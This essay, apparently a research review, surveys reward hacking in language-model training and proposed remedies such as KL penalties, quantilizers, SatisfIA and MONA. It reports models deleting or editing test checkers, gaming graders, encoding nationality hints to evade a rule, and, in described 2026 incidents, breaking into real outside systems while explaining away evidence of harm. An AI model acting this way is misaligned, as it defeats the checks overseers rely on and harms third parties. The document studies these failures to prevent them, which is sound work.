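Where the penalty applies may matter more than its size. A language model assigns probabilities to the tokens in the prompt as well as those in its response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises changes only in the prompt probabilities. On three tasks, this kept exploitation below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. None of the guarantees about whole episodes applies to this method, since the responses may change by any amount. The method seems to work by preserving how the model represents the task, which is closer to what a developer cares about than the wording of the answer.

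### Exploits as habits

The UK AISI models seem to have learned mostly a habit. When one reader deleted a trained model's reasoning and let it write only the final answer, it still exploited the tests in all 20 samples. It carried out the exploit correctly even though it failed completely at the programming problem. If the model had been planning the exploit in its written reasoning, deleting that reasoning should have disrupted the exploit more.

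Models may not need a written plan for simple exploits. UK AISI found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini could almost always find known exploits in several test environments without writing any reasoning. These models don't usually use the exploits, but if they did, a developer who looks only for written plans could miss it.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found an even more uniform habit. Its task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model could edit both its solution and the file that checked it. A seven-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on examples and then trained with reinforcement learning, exploited the setup in 85% of samples and removed the check in 99.96% of those. A three-billion-parameter model trained only with reinforcement learning tended instead to change the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. The models differed in size, so the comparison doesn't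 isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but the paper concludes that fine-tuning affected which exploit the model used as well as how often it used one.

If exploits are habits, what training rewards should matter more than how much training there is. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) supports this. It trained two models that had already learned rules of conduct, one with assigned rules and the other with rules grounded in values. It then gave them programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only an exploit could pass. The model with assigned rules exploited these tests 0.5% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning on code and 52% of the time after reinforcement learning in environments that rewarded exploits. For the model with rules grounded in values, the rates were 6.4% and 13%. On a different evaluation, however, ordinary training raised the rate for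 the model with assigned rules from 23% to 30%.

Limiting the amount of training can help prevent habits like these by giving them less time to form. Repairing the tests is more reliable because it removes the reward for the exploit.

### Whether small updates keep extreme strategies rare

The forum discussion about how important KL divergence is began with a more optimistic argument. In the 2010s, game-playing agents often found bizarre ways to score points, but this seems less common with language models. The argument was that training methods have moved over time towards raising reward while changing the probabilities of actions as little as possible, which should make a model less likely to do something extreme that it has never practised.

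The author's example is a model that learns to rescue a grandmother from a burning building. Training teaches it that carrying her out through the front door is good and leaving her inside is bad. The model usually won't blow up the building to get her out faster, even if it expects a high reward for this, unless similar strategies have worked for it before. The author concedes that this makes such failures rarer but does not rule them out. People really want a small change in outcomes, and a small change in the probabilities of actions is only a rough substitute.

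This view is quite plausible, because reinforcement learning tends to keep the trained model close to the starting model. The UK AISI experiment doesn't refute it, because the prompt described the exploits, so using them wasn't really an unexpected strategy.

The reply mentioned earlier was that a KL penalty mostly governs sentences, and a simple case shows how a model could learn a long-term plan despite it. Suppose an exploit depends on five choices, each of which the reference policy makes one time in ten. The whole sequence has a one in 100,000 chance, and making it certain takes 11.5 nats of KL divergence. In an episode of 10,000 tokens, that is about 0.001 nats per token, and the model has often taken each individual action before. A training run with over a million answers, like the one on the sail problem, would sample the sequence more than ten times on average. Small updates can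 therefore be enough for a model to learn a strategy that is very rare as a whole.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested whether training a model on some exploits makes it look for others. It used a set of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker, fine-tuning models on some of the exploits and testing them on the rest. After this training, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used the unfamiliar exploits more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models used them more often only when asked. The GPT-OSS result is hard to explain as a set of separate habits, and suggests that the models learned something more like "find out what the checker accepts". The Qwen models learned how to look for exploits without becoming more inclined to do it unprompted, which is roughly what the optimistic argument would predict.

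The optimistic argument is therefore strongest for short training on sound tests, where the model never practises anything like an exploit. It is weaker when the starting model can already plan, because the model can combine familiar steps into a new plan. Like the Sokoban experiments, none of these experiments varied a whole-episode KL budget for an agent known to plan, which would test the dispute most directly.

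### The incidents of 2026

The most serious examples of models pursuing proxies at run time come from heavily trained models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to retrieve a secret from a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

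Anthropic found that the models recklessly kept working on the task even when this could cause harm. Their reasoning was also biased, since they tended to explain away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. The secret was a proxy for skill at the exercise, and the models pursued it far outside the exercise.

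The case for planning is strongest in the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original run with some of the evidence changed. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns from that point.

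Habit could explain part of this. Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may have become too ready to assume they are in one. In samples of training episodes from five models, a classifier flagged roughly 2% to 4% for milder forms of biased reasoning. For Mythos 5, the most common form, which made up 42% of flagged cases, was reasoning that the tests wouldn't check something. The agent trained by Ivison and colleagues made the same kind of guess when it filled in its table by hand. But the flagged reasoning did not become more common during training, so training wasn't obviously rewarding it. Anthropic found no single cause.

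Imitation is a less satisfying explanation. People who take part in such exercises value persistence, and a model could have picked this up from what they write. But in simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. If these models learned from broadly similar human text, as seems likely, something in their later training or their capabilities must account for much of the difference. The rates are uncertain because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also said the situation was at least partly fake, which was true.

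These incidents show that a trained model can pursue a narrow measure of success for many hours and in ways that harm other people. They can't show what a lightly trained model would do, because Anthropic's models had gone through extensive reinforcement learning. The evidence closest to a controlled comparison is about the content of training. In a simplified simulation of an attack by another company's agents, none of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks carried it out in 38% of runs.

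## Training the planner itself to be mild

A cap on how far training moves a model doesn't determine how the model chooses among plans once it is in use. A developer could instead try to train the planner to be mild, so that it stops short of the extreme by itself. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, worked out a way to do this in January 2023.

### Letting the proxy's reliability set the selection

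The scheme needs a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a model of human programmers would write, and a proxy that scores them. The developer estimates the proxy's average error on ordinary plans by checking it against held-out examples. That error determines how selective the planner may be, because choosing from the top fraction q of plans multiplies the average error by at most 1/q. If the error averages 0.02 on ordinary plans, it averages at most 0.2 on the top tenth.

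Suppose the proxy scores ordinary plans evenly from 0 to 1, and k is its average error. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so its true value averages at least

$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{k}{q}.$$

With k = 0.02, this guarantee reaches its maximum of 0.8 at q = 0.2. Choosing from the top 1% would raise the average score to 0.995, but the error bound would be 2, more than the whole scale, so the guarantee would be worthless. With a proxy a hundred times more accurate, the planner could choose from the top 2% with a guarantee of 0.98.

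Gillen's own version uses a proxy that gives a probability density φ to each possible value of a plan. The developer needs a bound B on how badly this density fits the true value V over ordinary plans, which have the distribution γ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\gamma}\big[-\log \phi(V(\pi)\mid\pi)\big] \le B.$$

The 1/q rule then limits how much worse the fit can get after selection. The planner considers every value function that satisfies this limit and picks the distribution of plans with the best worst case. The result is often a quantilizer, but it can also leave out the highest-scoring plans if their proxy scores are too uncertain.

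The scheme needs the proxy to be reliable only on ordinary plans, where people can check it. But a loose bound makes the planner milder than necessary, and bounds from theory alone can be very loose. Gillen's example is a digit classifier with a theoretical error bound of about 16% and an estimated true error of 1.8%.

To train such a planner, the developer gives each plan π a weight L(π) and maximises

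$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}[\log L(\pi)] - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \gamma).$$

This is the KL-penalised objective with log L as the reward and β = 1. Its optimum reweights the ordinary plans by L, so a weight of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it gives a quantilizer. At this optimum, the limit on optimization in training is also the limit on how hard the planner optimizes at run time. Log 0 is negative infinity, so in practice the lower weight has to be a small positive number. If it is 0.001 and a tenth of ordinary plans are above the threshold, the ideal planner picks a plan below the threshold less than 1% of the time.

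### Planning one step at a time

An agent can't sample its whole plan at once, because it has to react to what happens. If it were as selective at each step as it would be when choosing a whole plan, the guarantee would break, because the factors from each step multiply. To keep the total factor at 10 over a ten-step plan, the agent could be no more selective at each step than choosing from the top 79% of actions.

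Gillen's solution is to sample each action in proportion to how often ordinary plans that include it succeed. Suppose ordinary programmers read the error message half the time. Their plans reach the threshold 18% of the time when they read it and 2% of the time when they don't, or 10% overall. The planner then reads the message with probability 0.9 and continues by sampling from the successful plans that begin that way. No complete plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it is among ordinary programmers. But the planner needs to know these success rates in advance, and Gillen asked readers for a fast way to estimate them.

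Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization* (2025), a research proposal for the 2025 AI Safety Camp, suggests adapting soft Q-learning, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. The main change is to cap the total reward smoothly at a target, so that the agent gains almost nothing by exceeding it. The proposal outlines a comparison with standard training on tasks with deliberate loopholes, but reports no experiments.

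Kolb warns that sampling from successful episodes can make an agent reckless when luck affects the outcome. Suppose releasing an untested patch earns 10 points one time in ten and otherwise crashes the server, while testing it first always earns 9. If the threshold for success is 10, the patch was released untested in every successful episode, so the agent always releases it untested. Ranking policies by their average reward avoids this, but is hard to break down into separate decisions.

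### A soft optimum and the network that training finds

The guarantee applies to the optimum of the training objective, which training may not reach. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that three kinds of error make trained models depart from their objectives, however well the objectives are specified. The network may be unable to represent the ideal policy (approximation error), the training data are finite (estimation error), and the training algorithm may stop at weights that are worse than the best available (optimization error).

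Such errors could matter a great deal for a soft planner. A network might learn to sample softly as a general procedure, or it might learn which plans a soft planner would produce in the training repositories and then search for the top-scoring plan in an unfamiliar one. Both networks would do equally well in training.

As a safeguard, the developer can run the reference model alongside the agent and stop the episode before any action that would make the sequence up to that point more than 1/q times as likely under the agent as under the reference model. Any harm the agent can cause then stays within the quantilizer's bound, on any input and whatever the network computes internally. This would probably make the agent much less useful, because small differences in probability accumulate over thousands of tokens and the check might stop most long episodes, including harmless ones.

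*Detect Goodhart and shut down* (Gillen, 2025) proposes testing the plan itself against goals that the system didn't use in planning. This is analogous to testing a model on new data to see whether it has overfit its training data. A reader objected that the test would also block clever, unconventional solutions. Gillen replied that a clever plan still achieves what people want, while a bad one exploits the difference between their stated goal and their actual goal. For a coding agent, the held-back goals could be hidden tests like those in SpecBench. The check depends on the quality of those goals, and an agent that has learned to predict them could plan around them.

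### Penalising computation and narrowing tasks

A developer could also discourage the network from searching. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a penalty on running time would favour learned habits over search, because it rewards doing the work during training. They expected a penalty on the length of the network's description to favour search, because a search algorithm can be described compactly.

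They also saw a drawback in penalising time, which is that it favours planners that aim at a ready-made proxy, because working out what serves the real goal takes longer. Humans, for example, want food and company, and don't calculate how each meal affects the spread of their genes. A coding agent under time pressure might likewise learn to aim at passing tests, because checking whether the software works takes longer.

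The penalty would mostly miss controllers such as the heat-seeking missile, because they don't compare options. *Selection vs Control* (Demski 2019) suggests that such a system could powerfully pursue the wrong thing without any search, though it probably wouldn't plan a betrayal. A limit on written reasoning has a similar weakness, since several of the models that UK AISI tested could find known exploits without any written reasoning.

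Narrower tasks reduce the benefit of learning to search, as the toy model of training showed. Hubinger and colleagues suggested building many specialised services instead of one general system. This might suit a program that only formats code, but it gives up most of what makes a general coding agent useful. The specialisation also has to start before pretraining, because a general model that has already learned to plan can use that ability on a narrow task.

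### Search that people write, with targets for goals

Developers can manage search they hard-code more easily than search the network learns. Hard-coding the search also makes it less useful for the network to learn its own. The network can then mainly predict how good each outcome is. Those predictions may still be wrong in unfamiliar situations, so hard-coded search needs to be mild too.

SatisfIA, a volunteer research project led by Jobst Heitzig, takes this approach. Its designers hold that people must write the rule for choosing actions rather than let it emerge from training. This excludes the design of most current agents, in which a single large network acts directly. Each SatisfIA agent has an aspiration, such as ending the week with 14 apples on average, and doesn't maximise anything about the world.

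The agent calculates the lowest and highest averages it could reach from its current state. If the target lies between them, it picks one action that would undershoot and one that would overshoot, and chooses between them at random with probabilities that give the right average. It then adjusts the target for its new state and repeats. The designers proved that this gives exactly the target average if the target is feasible and the agent's model of the world is correct.

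But an agent can hit its target exactly on average and still produce terrible outcomes. In their example, an agent with a target for the world's average temperature could randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. They therefore looked for simple rules to keep the agent's actions moderate, and tried them on a problem where the agent has a week to get its 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. One rule made it harvest the maximum on the first two days. Another made it wait four days and harvest the maximum on the last two. The rules failed because each used only one step of lookahead.

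SatisfIA began with reinforcement learning but ran into problems with the learning algorithms and switched to planning with a known model of the world. It therefore shows that an agent can aim for a target without maximising, but not that gradient descent would produce such an agent.

### Rewarding each step by its apparent merit

*MONA* comes closer to current practice because it trains ordinary networks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, combine "myopic optimization" with "non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later reward reinforces the earlier actions that led to it. Their method reinforces each action only by its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later:

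$$r_{\mathrm{MONA}}(s,a) = r_{\mathrm{immediate}}(s,a) + r_{\mathrm{approval}}(s,a).$$

The overseer must judge the action a in situation s without using what actually happens afterwards. An agent can then learn a long plan only if each step looks good to the overseer.

In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Under ordinary training, the reward for passing also reinforced the choice of tests. After about 500 steps, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

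In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The data rewarded discrimination, and an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points. With ordinary training, the model scored higher because it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. With MONA, it stayed at about 0.4.

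The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can earn more by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original team's released data. Ordinary training produced cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA produced none and gave the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. When Farquhar and colleagues started from an agent that always cheated, MONA also trained the cheating away, in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, not just whether the agent discovers the cheat.

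The results depend on where the approval comes from. When the team based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the hints about nationality returned, because they influenced the frozen copy too. Heath replaced the grid's ideal overseer with one that had learned its judgements from examples. The best agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and an agent that rarely completes a task has little chance to cheat at it.

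Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as code that looks up the expected answers. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought were weak enough that monitoring and repairs would do. The incidents of 2026 make that judgement look less secure.

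The main limitation for run-time optimization is that short-sighted training needn't produce a short-sighted model. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that if approval reflects an action's long-term effects, planning ahead helps a model choose actions that win approval. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, agreed, but thought small mistakes in approval were much less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small mistakes in a reward for outcomes, because an overseer would disapprove of an agent's first steps towards taking control. Ngo doubted this for very capable agents. For example, an overseer judging the first paragraph of a long, manipulative novel might have to predict the rest in enough detail to be manipulated by it.

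MONA also limits training, but it targets multi-step exploits rather than the trained model's distance from the starting model. It removes a reason to learn such exploits, though a starting model that can already plan may still use them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

### Agents that build maximizers

A mild agent can also undo its own mildness by building a maximizer. Arbital's example is again the AI that paints a car pink and accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. Replacing itself with a maximizer, or building a separate one, would easily meet that standard and might take less effort than painting the car, just as a person might find it easier to build an AI for a job than to do the job. A coding agent could do something similar by writing a short script that generates patches until every test passes.

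Arbital calls such an agent reflectively consistent, because it approves of its own way of choosing, but not reflectively stable, because it approves of other ways too. SatisfIA's designers acknowledge that their agents might also get others to maximise, but place the problem outside the project's scope.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has pointed out that not every non-maximizer would become a maximizer. An agent that wants exactly 14 apples has no use for a machine that harvests six a day, because it would end the week with 42. But if the agent only needs to average 14, it could run that machine one time in three and harvest nothing otherwise.

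Quantilizers should be less likely to build a stronger optimizer, according to Arbital, because they aren't indifferent between doing so and staying as they are. By the 1/q rule, if the reference policy builds a maximizer in one task in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so in at most one in 10,000. This is good protection for a single task, but over 10,000 tasks it allows up to one maximizer on average, which may be enough to defeat the purpose of using a quantilizer.

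Gillen doubted that quantilizers are always reflectively stable, and suggested penalising plans that would gain much more power than people expect of the agent. A reader replied that quantilizers can be stable, citing work by Alex Appel that was not yet public. Gillen may have become less optimistic, and now says that most of what he wrote before mid-2023 doesn't represent his current views on how difficult alignment is.

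### Whether an agent has to chase a score

The schemes above, apart from SatisfIA's, still give the agent a score to raise, and try to limit the resulting damage. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and Garrett Baker have argued that developers shouldn't build agents that choose plans by maximising the output of an evaluator, which they call a grader. Such an agent has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes. Turner distinguishes it from an agent that uses a grader to help it pursue something else. For example, someone planning a fun day may ask whether each idea sounds fun, but would reject a plan that only tricks them into expecting fun, whereas someone who wanted the answer "yes" for its own sake would accept it.

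Gillen answered that any useful agent must internally do something equivalent to optimizing against a grader, and that Turner and Baker had offered no concrete alternative. Turner pointed to other essays that described one, including an outline in code. Gillen admitted misunderstanding the original essay and agreed to remove the passage. They still hadn't settled whether Turner's agent was a kind of soft optimizer. Turner thought an agent can be good at achieving its goals without coming close to picking the highest-scoring plan.

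Turner's distinction describes what a developer wants from a coding agent, which is to care about working software and treat the tests as evidence. Training an agent to do this is hard because an agent that cares about the software and one that cares only about the tests earn the same reward whenever the tests are right. To favour the former, a developer would need tasks whose tests are wrong in known ways, and would have to reward the agent for reporting the fault instead of passing the tests.
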